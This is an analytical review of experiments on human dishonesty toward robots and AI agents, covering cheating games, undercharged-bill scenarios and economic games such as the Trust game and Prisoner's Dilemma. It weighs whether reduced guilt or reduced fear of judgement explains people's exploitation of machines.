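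This conclusion is too strong. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared the three groups with each other. With only 21 to 26 people per group, one group can be significantly above chance and another not, even if the real difference between them is small or zero. The die also followed a fixed sequence in which the bottom face had the higher number in 12 of the 20 rolls, so an honest player who noticed the pattern could do better than chance.

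Players reported feeling about equally watched by the two robots (3.6 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5). If the talking robot really failed to deter cheating, feeling watched isn't enough to keep people honest. In her thesis, Petisca suggests that a robot deters cheating if it gives no sign of its limits or if it shows that it can catch a cheat. Scripted speech might reveal that a robot doesn't understand what the player is doing.

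Her next experiments support the second part of this idea. Petisca and colleagues (2022), in *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot*, ran an experiment with 123 people, some of whom played with a robot that intervened when they cheated. The thesis reports that this reduced cheating over the course of the game. But a robot that notices cheating also removes the secrecy that makes lying about a coin toss safe, so people may have cheated less because they felt caught rather than because they felt they had wronged the robot. Petisca then tried a more supportive robot, to make players think of themselves in terms of their relationships with others, but this didn't make the robot's awareness any more effective at reducing cheating.

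A robot on a screen seems to have less influence. Petisca found that people playing at home cheated as much with a video of a robot looking at them as without it. *Cheating in the Presence of a Robot* (Esteves, Petisca and Paiva, 2018) describes what may be the same experiment, in which 160 people played a dice game online, half of them with a moving picture of a robot. People's scores for honesty and humility on a personality test predicted cheating only in the group with the robot. The same trait went with lower success rates among the 25 people who played beside the talking robot in the 2019 study. Perhaps a robot reminds people who already value honesty to behave well and has little effect on others, but the studies were small and the researchers looked at several groups.

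### Honesty toward robots in Europe and Japan

In these studies, the robot was a bystander or ran the game, but in *Can Robots Trust Us?* (Diana, Hortensius and Kret, 2025) it was a partner. Two hundred Europeans, about half of them in a laboratory and half from the general public, played a coin-toss game in which they could cheat. The partners were a human, a humanoid avatar on a screen and a machine-like robot. The researchers also varied the partners' pupil size, using contact lenses for the humans, because people had been more honest toward partners with large pupils in earlier research.

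In the preliminary results, Europeans were more honest with humans than with the artificial partners. Large pupils seemed to increase the difference, while small pupils tended to reduce it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 75 people in Japan. These participants seemed about equally dishonest toward humans and artificial partners, except for a slight difference between humans and avatars with small pupils.

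Japanese people express more favourable attitudes toward robots and avatars than Europeans do, which might explain the contrast. But "equally dishonest" could mean that the Japanese players were as honest with robots as Europeans are with humans, or that they were as dishonest with humans as Europeans are with robots. Diana and colleagues don't report the cheating rates that would show which is right. The Japanese sample was also less than half the size of the European one, so it was more likely to miss a real difference.

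Diana and colleagues recorded changes in the players' own pupils during the game but haven't yet reported the results. They plan to add heart rate, skin conductance, facial expressions and brain activity in a later study. They hope to find bodily signs of honesty and dishonesty and see whether these differ between human and robot partners. Even if lying to a robot produced a weaker reaction, that would not show that the difference was due to guilt.

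### A cashier that doesn't learn

*Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (University of Turku, 2026) describes a series of studies in which people imagined that a cashier had accidentally undercharged them. The cashier was either a human or a robot, and either a fast or a slow learner, meaning more or less able to improve when customers reported its errors. People were more inclined to keep the money when a robot cashier was a slow learner, but a human cashier's speed of learning made no difference.

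One possible reason is that reporting an error returns money to the store and also helps the cashier avoid the same mistake. If the robot can't learn, only the first reason to report remains. The same should be true of a slow human, but customers may feel sorry for a struggling cashier or worry that the store will take the shortfall out of the cashier's wages. The store loses the same amount whether the cashier is a robot or a human, so people who kept the money only from the slow robot were not responding to the size of the loss.

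People may act differently at a real till than they imagine they would. *Robots' Ability to Learn from Errors* (Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, measured whether people intended to report an error, not whether they did. People with more narcissistic traits were more likely to say they would report it, which may mean that some respondents wanted to look good.

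Buttazzoni and colleagues' statistical analysis also suggested that a robot's ability to learn changed people's intentions by changing how they felt. People may have felt guiltier about taking advantage of a robot that can improve, but irritation with a machine that keeps making the same mistake would fit the result just as well.

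## Is it missing guilt or missing judgement that loosens honesty toward machines?

Consumer researchers usually study this with a case in which a shop or restaurant undercharges a customer, who then decides whether to say so. People tend to be a bit less willing to report the mistake when a machine made it. Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, attribute this to people expecting to feel less guilt about taking advantage of a machine. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, attribute it to people worrying less about how a machine will judge them.

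The evidence doesn't show whether one of these explanations is right or both are, mainly because neither team measured the feeling that the other considers the cause.

### Guilt about an undercharged bill

In their first study, Giroux and colleagues asked 128 online workers to imagine a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour. The bill came from either a waitress or an AI system. Participants said whether they would take advantage of the mistake, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). They then rated how guilty, irresponsible and accountable they would feel if they kept quiet.

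Honest intentions averaged 5.00 with the waitress and 4.12 with the AI system, and expected guilt averaged 5.50 and 4.70. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. Whether the waitress or the AI system produced the bill accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

The second study had 303 participants. They imagined discovering, after they had left a store, that it had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. They had paid a human cashier, an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine. These were the average ratings from 1 to 7:

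| | Human cashier | AI checkout | Self-checkout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to report the error | 5.60 | 5.03 | 4.48 |
| Expected guilt about not reporting it | 5.52 | 5.10 | 4.83 |

When people had paid a human rather than a machine, they were more willing to report the error and expected to feel guiltier if they didn't. They were also more willing to report it after using the AI checkout than the self-checkout, but the difference in expected guilt between the two machines could be due to chance. Expected guilt was lower with machines, but even with the self-checkout it averaged well above the midpoint of the scale.

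Giroux and colleagues also asked how likely the store was to notice the error, how avoidable and how honest the mistake was, and how much empathy people felt for the cashier or machine. The answers didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so fear of getting caught probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers didn't ask whether people worried about what the cashier or machine would think of them.

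In Giroux and colleagues' third study, 147 people rated AI from 0 ("very similar to machine") to 100 ("very similar to human") before imagining the AI checkout. Those who saw AI as more humanlike were more willing to report the error and expected more guilt, but these ratings explained less than 5% of the variation in either. The researchers didn't vary how humanlike the AI was, so people who rated it differently may also have differed in other ways, such as a tendency to give high ratings to everything.

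*AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. Its four studies found that people behaved less ethically with AI and robots than with humans because they expected to feel less guilty. The researchers also ruled out several other explanations, including how warm, competent or good at detecting cheating the machine seemed. Giving the machines humanlike features reduced the unethical behavior, but this result fits both the guilt and the judgement explanations. A humanlike machine may seem better able to form an opinion of a customer, and also more like someone the customer could wrong.

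### How mediation analysis works

Both sides rely on mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether the effect of one thing on another runs through a third. Giroux and colleagues used it to test whether an AI system makes people less honest by making them expect less guilt. With the numbers from their restaurant study, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the total effect on honesty. Honest intentions were 5.00 with the waitress and 4.12 with the AI system, a difference of 0.88.
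2. Find the effect on guilt. This was 5.50 with the waitress and 4.70 with the AI system, a difference of 0.80.
3. Find how guilt and honesty go together among people who dealt with the same agent. Each extra point of expected guilt went with about 0.87 extra points of honest intention.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3. This gives 0.80 × 0.87 ≈ 0.70, the "indirect effect", which is the part of the difference in honesty that the analysis attributes to guilt.
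5. Subtract the indirect effect from the total. The remaining 0.18 is the "direct effect", which guilt does not account for.

Giroux and colleagues report effects half this size, apparently because they coded the two groups as −1 and 1, which are two units apart. The figure in step 3 follows from their other results.

To check whether the indirect effect could be due to chance, a computer draws thousands of new samples at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect for each. In the restaurant study, the middle 95% of the results ran from about 0.11 to 1.33. This range excludes zero, so the indirect effect is statistically significant. But the range is so wide that guilt might account for anywhere from a small part of the difference in honesty to all of it.

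In the store study, the same method showed that guilt accounted for part of the difference between the cashier and each machine, but showed no clear role for guilt in the difference between the AI checkout and the self-checkout.

### Why the numbers can't show that guilt is the cause

Participants were randomly assigned to the waitress or the AI system, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the AI system lowered both honest intentions and expected guilt (steps 1 and 2). But expected guilt was not itself randomly assigned, so its link with honesty in step 3 may have another cause.

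Suppose expected guilt has no influence on honesty. Conscientious people would probably report more errors and expect more guilt than others, so each extra point of expected guilt could still be associated with 0.87 more points of honesty. If the AI system also made people less honest for an unrelated reason, such as the lack of anyone to judge them, the analysis would still attribute 0.70 of the 0.88 points to guilt.

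The influence could also run from intention to guilt. Participants said what they would do before they rated their guilt, and someone who has just admitted they would keep the money may justify it by saying they wouldn't feel bad. If the same calculation is done with guilt as the outcome and intention as the link, a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads suggests that intentions would account for about two-thirds of the difference in guilt. Statistically, this explanation does almost as well as the original.

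A stronger test would change how guilty people expect to feel and measure whether their honesty changes. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that the restaurant takes any shortfall out of its staff's wages. If people are less honest with the AI system because they don't think keeping the money would hurt anyone, this information should make them more honest with it and narrow the gap. The information wouldn't change what the waitress or the AI system could think of them.

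### Worry about making a bad impression

Espartel and colleagues began with a pilot study in which 94 people read about Sam, a traveller who had lost a suitcase with £500 worth of belongings. The airline paid up to £1,500 without asking for proof. On average, people guessed that Sam would claim £726 if an employee handled the claim and £807 if an AI did. These guesses show what people expect of others, but not what they would do themselves.

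In the first main study, 128 people imagined buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10% discount. In the scenario, they had trouble with the coupon and asked for help in an online chat, from either an employee called Alex or a chatbot. A confirmation email then showed that Alex or the chatbot had mistakenly applied a 30% discount, saving them an extra £200. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that they would keep the money, that keeping it would be acceptable and that most people would keep it. Higher ratings meant less honesty, and they averaged 4.74 with Alex and 5.41 with the chatbot.

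Participants also rated how much they worried that the agent would form a bad impression of them or judge them negatively. This worry was 0.65 points lower with the chatbot, and each one-point decrease in worry was associated with a 0.54-point increase in willingness to keep the money. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.35, about half of the total difference in willingness of 0.67.

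Espartel and colleagues write that felt judgement "fully accounts" for the effect because the remaining 0.31 was not statistically significant. But 0.31 is nearly half the difference, and a study of 128 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. The result has the same weakness as the guilt studies, because the researchers measured how judged people felt but didn't control it.

Alex also replied personally and apologised for the inconvenience, while the chatbot followed its "automated protocol". People may have been more honest with Alex because they liked Alex or felt grateful, which has little to do with guilt or judgement. Testing an apologetic chatbot and a curt employee would help separate the effect of kindness from the effect of being human.

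### What if nobody will find out?

The second main study, with 241 people, used the same story, but some participants read in the email that nobody audited the discounts, and others that a weekly audit would catch any mistake. People were again more willing to keep the money after dealing with the chatbot and less worried about its opinion.

The averages in this study are hard to interpret. Espartel and colleagues report an average of 6.56 for the chatbot, with a standard deviation of 2.53, on a scale they say ends at 7. An average that close to the top leaves little room for the answers to vary, so the standard deviation could be at most about 1.6. Either the scale was longer than the paper states or one of the figures is wrong.

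Espartel and colleagues found that the path through felt judgement was strongest when an audit was unlikely and participants had a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral was not very important to their self-image. They argue that either a strong conscience or the risk of detection can keep people honest, so felt judgement matters most when both are missing.

This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear the agent's judgement. If nobody will discover that the customer noticed the mistake and kept quiet, Alex has no reason to think badly of them. People who worry anyway may be imagining what Alex would think if Alex knew, which is close to having a guilty conscience. The ratings of felt judgement may therefore partly measure guilt, which the researchers meant to treat separately.

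### A failed attempt to make people feel judged

The third main study tried to change how judged participants felt, instead of only measuring it. Before reading the laptop story, half of the 196 participants wrote about a time they had worried that someone was judging them. The others described a typical day.

The writing task didn't significantly change how judged people felt by the chatbot. Espartel and colleagues conclude that feeling judged depends on whether people think the agent can judge them, and that reminders of being judged can't make up for the lack of that belief. But the task didn't make people feel more judged by Alex either. Worry about Alex's opinion averaged 3.16 after writing about a typical day and 3.07 after writing about being judged. Since Alex can judge people, the simplest explanation is that the task was too weak to make anyone feel more judged by the agent in the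 story.

The other results are also mixed for the judgement explanation. Worry about the agent's opinion was about 1.6 points lower with the chatbot than with Alex, a much bigger drop than in the first laptop study. If this worry were what kept people honest, the difference in honesty should have grown too, but it shrank from 0.67 to 0.48 points and was no longer statistically significant. When participants had to choose between keeping the £200 and reporting the mistake, their choices did not differ significantly between Alex and the chatbot. With fewer than 200 participants, this could be due to chance, but the choice was the closest any of these studies came to measuring what people would actually do.

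### Did the judgement studies rule out guilt?

In their abstract, Espartel and colleagues list guilt, entitlement and moral disengagement among the explanations that their results count against. But they did not measure guilt in any of their studies. The questionnaire items in the appendix cover felt judgement, entitlement, self-control, moral disengagement, moral identity, familiarity with AI and avoidance of it. The paper's table of earlier research also lists no measure of guilt for the new studies.

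Later in the paper, they make a weaker claim. They do not dispute explanations based on guilt, and they suggest that lower guilt may result from feeling less judged. Their data are compatible with this, but they have not tested it.

Entitlement, the sense of deserving special treatment, has little support as an explanation. It was no higher among people who dealt with the chatbot in the first laptop study, and its indirect effect was close to zero in both studies that tested it.

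The evidence against moral disengagement is much weaker. Moral disengagement means talking oneself out of one's usual standards, for example by deciding that a company has only itself to blame for its mistakes. In the second laptop study, its estimated indirect effect was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for felt judgement. The estimate was less precise, and its 95% range of −0.06 to 0.29 includes zero, so it wasn't statistically significant. But the range also includes effects larger than 0.16, so the study doesn't rule out moral disengagement.

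### Lost face, easy excuses and other explanations

Liang, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *The robot won't look at you*, propose that the relevant feeling is anticipatory face loss, the expectation of losing standing in other people's eyes. This is closer to shame than to guilt. It overlaps with fear of judgement, but the judgement needn't come from whoever is serving the customer. Someone who pockets extra change from a robot could still lose face in front of the queue. If face loss is the relevant feeling, people should be more honest with a robot in a crowded shop than in an empty one.

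Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *The impact of AI identity disclosure on consumer unethical behavior* (2024), studied how customers behave when a company tells them they are dealing with an AI. They also found that disclosure affects unethical behavior through how judged customers feel. Espartel and colleagues built on this work by comparing AI with human employees.

*Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* (Lei, Xie and Peng, 2025) reports one field study and four scenario experiments in which people were more likely to behave unethically with an AI in the role of a servant than with one in the role of a partner. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement. The laptop study compared an AI with a human, so the two findings are compatible. People might find it easier to excuse themselves for cheating a servant than a partner, even if they find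 it no easier with AI in general than with humans.

Espartel and colleagues' table of earlier research also includes two studies that looked at several explanations at once. Zhu, Liang and Zhang (2025) used insurance and restaurant scenarios, and linked unethical behavior toward AI to both lower guilt and people's beliefs about who was responsible. They also measured shame. Deng, Chang and Xia (2026) compared service by humans, robots and both together, and examined social pressure and the sense of being monitored electronically. These could have opposite effects, because a robot may seem less judgemental than a waiter, but customers may also suspect that it has a camera.

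Because these feelings overlap, we learn little about the others from a finding that one of them "mediates" the effect. People who feel less guilty about keeping money probably also feel less ashamed, worry less about others' opinions and find it easier to make excuses. A study that measures only one of these feelings may attribute to it the influence of all of them.

### Could both explanations be right?

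Guilt doesn't require an audience, so people can feel it without fearing judgement. They can also fear judgement without feeling guilty. The Mendoza School of Business describes seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, in which Jianna Jin and two colleagues studied how the wish to avoid embarrassment affects shoppers' dealings with chatbots. The products included haemorrhoid medication and anti-wrinkle cream. Buying these wrongs nobody, so a shopper who would rather not be seen with them feels embarrassed but not guilty.

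But in the case of an undercharged bill, one feeling may lead to the other. Customers dealing with a waitress might think about how they would look to her, which would remind them that keeping the money is wrong and make them expect to feel guilty. With a machine, they would not start thinking this way. If so, guilt would explain the difference in honesty in a study that measured only guilt, and judgement would explain it in a study that measured only judgement, which is what the two teams found.

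Guilt could also lead people to expect judgement, since those who feel guilty often assume that others would think badly of them. Or both could depend on whether people see a mind in the machine, without either causing the other.

Ratings from different studies suggest that fear of the agent's judgement can't explain most of the guilt. In the third laptop study, people hardly worried about the chatbot's opinion, rating their worry at about 1.5 out of 7 on average. Yet people in Giroux and colleagues' studies expected considerable guilt about keeping money after an AI's mistake, averaging 4.70 and 5.10 out of 7. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and participants differed, but most of this guilt probably has other sources, such as people's own standards or concern for the business that loses the money. Feeling judged by a human could still explain the extra guilt with a waitress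 or cashier.

Measuring both feelings in one study would help but wouldn't be enough, for the same reasons that measuring one isn't. Researchers could instead vary whether the agent ever learns what the customer did. For example, a cashier working their last day might undercharge a customer and never hear about it. If people are honest because they fear the cashier's judgement, they should treat this cashier much as they would treat a machine. If they are honest because they would feel guilty, the cashier's ignorance should matter much less.

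The Zurich coin-toss experiment comes close to the opposite test, because it varied the audience but not who lost the money. Its results favour the audience explanation, although talking to one of the researchers may also have made the students feel guiltier about taking the researchers' money.

### Is the robot a victim or an audience?

Feeling guilty *toward* a robot for keeping its money would suggest that people saw it as a victim, and therefore as a moral patient. Fearing its judgement would suggest only that they saw it as an observer whose opinion mattered. A person can care what a strict examiner thinks without believing that a wrong answer harms the examiner.

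Giroux and colleagues asked how guilty people would feel about not reporting the error, but not toward whom, so the guilt studies don't show whether people see AI as a lesser victim than a human. The restaurant or store loses the money in every version, so a customer might always feel guilty toward the owner. They might also feel guilty toward the waitress, who could get into trouble. With an AI system, there is one less person to feel guilty toward. This would produce the same results even if nobody regarded the AI as a victim.

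The empathy ratings in the store study also give little reason to think that people's guilt was directed at whoever or whatever served them. If people felt guiltier with the cashier because they saw the cashier as a victim, they should also have felt more empathy for the cashier than for a self-checkout machine, but the ratings did not differ significantly. Perhaps people were thinking of the store, or perhaps the empathy questions made little sense when applied to a machine.

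Research on mind perception suggests a way to separate the two roles. People who fear a robot's judgement presumably see agency in it, while people who think they can wrong it presumably see a capacity for experience. Giroux and colleagues' measures of human-likeness don't distinguish agency from experience. In the restaurant study, they asked how "mindful", "thinking" and "conscious" the waitress or AI system seemed, and in the third study they used a single scale from machine to human.

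Researchers could describe one robot cashier as a shrewd judge of people that feels nothing, and another as able to suffer but unable to understand what customers are doing. People should be more honest with the shrewd robot if they are honest because they want to look good, and with the one that can suffer if they are honest because they don't want to wrong the robot, provided the loss would fall on the robot and not just on the store.

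## Do people feel guilty after exploiting a cooperative machine?

In the studies of undercharged bills, people predicted how guilty they would feel about an act they only imagined, and a store or restaurant bore the loss. Economic games avoid both problems, because players make real choices for money, the machine is the partner left with less, and researchers can ask players how guilty they feel right after playing. Americans who took advantage of a cooperative AI in these games reported very little guilt, and less than those who took advantage of a human. Japanese players reported more guilt toward the AI than the Americans did. However, in most of these games nobody received the machine's earnings, so the Americans may have felt little guilt because they noticed that no person lost anything.

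### The Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with none. Each point was worth two cents, so exploiting a trusting partner earned an extra 60 cents and cost the partner $1.40.

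The second player's choice is a good test of exploitation. This player already knows that the partner has cooperated, so taking the 100 points can't be a precaution against a selfish partner.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, which means acting selfishly. Each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing. People may defect because they are greedy or because they expect their partner to defect. To tell these reasons apart, researchers ask players to predict their partner's choice. Players who expect cooperation and defect anyway are trying to exploit their partner. Karpus and colleagues use the term "algorithm exploitation" for taking advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of an equally cooperative human.

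### Guilt as a number in an equation

The claim that people don't feel guilty about exploiting machines goes back to two earlier papers. In *People Show Envy, Not Guilt, When Making Decisions with Machines* (2015), Celso de Melo and Jonathan Gratch had participants divide money with humans or machines. They analysed the choices with a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. If a player gets *x* and the partner gets *y*, the outcome is worth this much to the player:

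- *x* − *α*(*y* − *x*) if the partner is ahead
- *x* − *β*(*x* − *y*) if the player is ahead

De Melo and Gratch found that people acted as if they felt as much envy (*α*) toward machines as toward humans, but less guilt (*β*).

In the Trust game, the second player values the cooperative outcome at 70, since both players earn the same. The selfish outcome is worth 100 − 100*β*, so the model predicts that anyone whose *β* is above 0.3 will cooperate. Someone with a *β* of 0.5 toward humans and 0.1 toward machines would therefore cooperate with a human and exploit a machine.

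But *β* only summarises what people choose. It may be low because they feel no guilt, or because they think a machine has no use for money. Using a low *β* to explain why people exploit machines mostly restates that they do.

De Melo, Stacy Marsella and Gratch then published *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (2016), which found similar levels of envy toward machines and humans but considerably less guilt toward machines. The title overstates the result by implying that people felt no guilt at all.

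### Nine experiments with a cooperative AI

People might cooperate less with machines because they don't trust machines to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues set out in 2021 to test this explanation against algorithm exploitation. They told participants, recruited through an American online labour market, that their partner was either another person or an AI under development to reason much as humans do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. These were the cooperation rates in five of the games:

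| Game | With a human | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

Distrust doesn't explain the pattern. In the Trust game, 79% of second players expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83% expected an AI to. First players, who depend on their partner's cooperation, trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a human. The big difference was among second players, who could profit from their partner's trust.

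Chicken is like the Prisoner's Dilemma except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate in Chicken, 73% cooperated with a human and 57% with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 71% and 54%.

The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply like beating machines. Each player gets 100 points if both cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 and the partner gets nothing, so defecting beats the partner but earns the defector 50 points less than mutual cooperation. Few people did this, and the small difference between human and AI partners could be due to chance. People exploited the AI when they gained points by it, but they weren't much inclined to give up points just to beat it.

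In the Trust game, a trusting first player may just be hoping for 70 points, so Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to make the partner's kindness unmistakable. Player one opens by cooperating, and player two then takes a risk that offers no extra reward if it pays off. Player one then chooses between two stars for each player and four stars for player one alone, with each star worth 50 cents. Only 22% shared with a kind AI, compared with 43% with a kind human.

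Afterwards, people who had exploited a kind AI reported significantly less guilt than those who had exploited a kind human. Guilt differed more between the two groups than any other feeling the researchers asked about. The paper's highlights say that people feel guilty when they exploit humans "but not when they exploit AI agents". Like de Melo's title, this overstates the result, since people reported less guilt about exploiting AI rather than none.

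Karpus and colleagues also suggest that when humans cooperate, each sacrifices a chance of a better deal for the sake of the other. If people think an AI is only carrying out its program, they may see no sacrifice that they ought to return. A second player who thinks this way could keep the 100 points without feeling guilty, whether or not the AI could suffer.

### Players in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the instructions, paid similar amounts in yen and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans in the earlier study. They expected Japanese players to exploit the AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did.

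| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Japanese players did not cooperate significantly less with the AI than with a human in either game. The paper's abstract says that algorithm exploitation is "absent in Japan", but the study can't establish this. Japanese second players cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI than with a human. Among these players and those in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected cooperation, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues calculate that if the true difference is the size they observed, a study like theirs would have only a 23% chance of detecting it.

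There is better evidence that Japanese players exploit AI less than Americans do. Among American second players, the odds of cooperating with the AI were about a sixth of the odds of cooperating with a human, compared with about two-thirds in Japan. The Japanese figure is 3.9 times the American one, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 10.6. If the countries were alike, the ratio would be 1, which is outside that range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among players who expected cooperation, the corresponding ratio was 1.8, and its range of about 0.5 to 5.9 includes 1, so the countries may not differ there.

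### How exploiters felt

Karpus and colleagues had players rate six emotions after each game, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). Among players who had defected against a cooperative partner, Americans rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese players rated their guilt toward an AI at 2.5 on average, and none of their six emotions differed significantly between human and AI partners.

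Even the Americans who exploited a human didn't feel very guilty. The difference between 1.5 and 0.7 is barely statistically significant after a correction for testing six emotions. It also rests on a small sample, since the published statistics imply that only about 40 Americans had exploited a human.

The comparison may still understate how differently Americans feel about the two partners, because only people who exploited their partner rated their guilt. In the Trust game, a quarter of second players exploited a human and two-thirds exploited an AI. If expecting to feel guilty deters people, most of those who would have felt terrible about exploiting a human cooperated instead, and the few who did exploit one were unusually untroubled. The larger group that exploited the AI probably included many people who would not have exploited a human. Assigning everyone to exploit their partner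 would avoid this problem, but people may not feel guilty about something they didn't choose.

For the difference between countries, it helps to see all six emotions. These were the averages after exploiting an AI:

| Emotion | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Angry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Disappointed | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Happy | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Victorious | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Relieved | 4.5 | 5.1 |

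Japanese players who exploited their partner felt somewhat guilty but were also very happy with the result. All six Japanese averages are closer to the middle of the scale than the American ones. A general habit of avoiding extreme answers would produce this pattern, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese players reported extreme emotions as readily as Americans did after mutual cooperation.

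A stricter test is whether the countries differ more when the victim is an AI than when it is a human, since a habit of giving moderate answers should affect both cases. For guilt, they did differ more, with a ratio of about 3.0 (*p* = 0.031). But after the researchers allowed for players' age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics, the ratio fell to 2.6 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). The equivalent result for disappointment held up much better. So the strongest evidence that Japanese and American players feel differently about exploiting AI concerns disappointment, which isn't necessarily moral. Someone who keeps all the money may be disappointed in themselves or in how the game went.

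### Does guilt explain the difference between the countries?

Karpus and colleagues propose that Japanese people exploit AI less because they feel worse about it. They propose this cautiously because they had no hypotheses about emotions before the study and found only a correlation. They also asked about guilt after players had made their choices and seen the results, so the guilt players reported can't have caused those choices. Anticipated guilt could have influenced them, but nobody measured it.

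Karpus works at LMU Munich, and the university's press release, LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), is less cautious. According to the release, Westerners feel remorse about exploiting a human but not a machine, while people in Japan feel guilt equally in both cases. It attributes to the researchers the suggestion that the difference in behavior "stems from guilt", without mentioning that the evidence is correlational. The release also extends the contrast to Europe, although this study compared only Japan and the United States. (The paper does cite earlier evidence of algorithm exploitation in the United Kingdom.)

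If guilt does matter, it is still unclear whom the Japanese players felt guilty toward. They may have thought the AI itself could be wronged, and Karpus and colleagues cite a survey in which Japanese respondents were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel. But the researchers also suggest that Japanese players may have cared more about their reputation, even with a machine, or been more likely to imagine a human who would gain or lose from the AI's performance. In that last case, they would have felt guilty toward the imagined human rather than the AI.

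The data are also old by the standards of AI. The Japanese players took part between June and August 2021, and the American results appeared in June of that year, before the release of ChatGPT. The AI in the games was a label with a short description, and it didn't talk.

### Who gets the machine's money?

A human who loses 70 points in the Trust game is $1.40 poorer, but whether anyone is poorer when the AI loses them depends on what the researchers do with the AI's earnings. In the comparison between Japan and the United States, the AI's points benefited no one, and the researchers didn't suggest to players that they did. A player who believes that only people can lose money has no reason to feel guilty about taking all the points.

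For *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines. They found that researchers differed widely in how they handled the machine's payoff and what they told participants about it. They then tested the main variants on 1,198 people. Participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and more inclined to reciprocate, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. When the instructions didn't mention the machine's earnings, participants showed little concern for it.

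This suggests that much of people's apparent indifference to machines arises because nobody can spend the points a machine earns. Some of the kindness people show to machines may also be meant to benefit a human, and that kindness would be poor evidence that they see a machine as a moral patient.

People seem less reluctant to exploit a machine that earns money for an institution than to exploit a person. In four of their nine experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented. Players still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, more people cooperated than in earlier experiments, which the researchers attribute partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

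Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated as often with the agent as with a human, which fits the idea that people treat the two alike when a human benefits. But when the same partners played repeatedly, people cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

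People may forget about the human behind the agent as the game goes on. But repetition also changes the incentives, because an exploited partner can retaliate in the next round. If players expected an artificial agent to retaliate less than a human would, they had a selfish reason to exploit it more often, whatever they felt about its owner.

People may also cooperate less when their partner is a human who uses AI. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) reports that people contributed less to a group project when they knew that other members might consult an AI. They felt more distant from those members and thought that smaller contributions were appropriate. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) covers related research on language models that act for another person. In both cases a human could lose money, so people's lower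 cooperation when AI is involved can't be explained only by the fact that money is worthless to machines.

### Measuring the machine penalty

The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines. It includes algorithm exploitation, but also cases where people don't cooperate because they expect the machine to behave badly.

The effect of believing that a partner is a machine is hard to measure because machines often behave differently from humans, especially in repeated games. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, solved this problem by deceiving some participants. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four. Every player was human, but the researchers told participants in some groups that their three partners were machines. Any difference between the groups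 must therefore come from that belief and from how players then reacted to each other.

In each of 20 rounds, four players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players. For each token contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 tokens overall and the other three gained 0.4 each.

People who thought their partners were machines contributed about 3 tokens less per round (95% range 2.4 to 4.0). But when the researchers said that only one or two of the other players were machines, contributions did not differ from those in groups participants believed were all human. This suggests that a single human who stands to benefit is enough to make people contribute, since a dislike of cooperating with machines would probably have left a smaller gap in the mixed groups rather than none. However, Makovi and colleagues included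 the mixed groups only for exploration.

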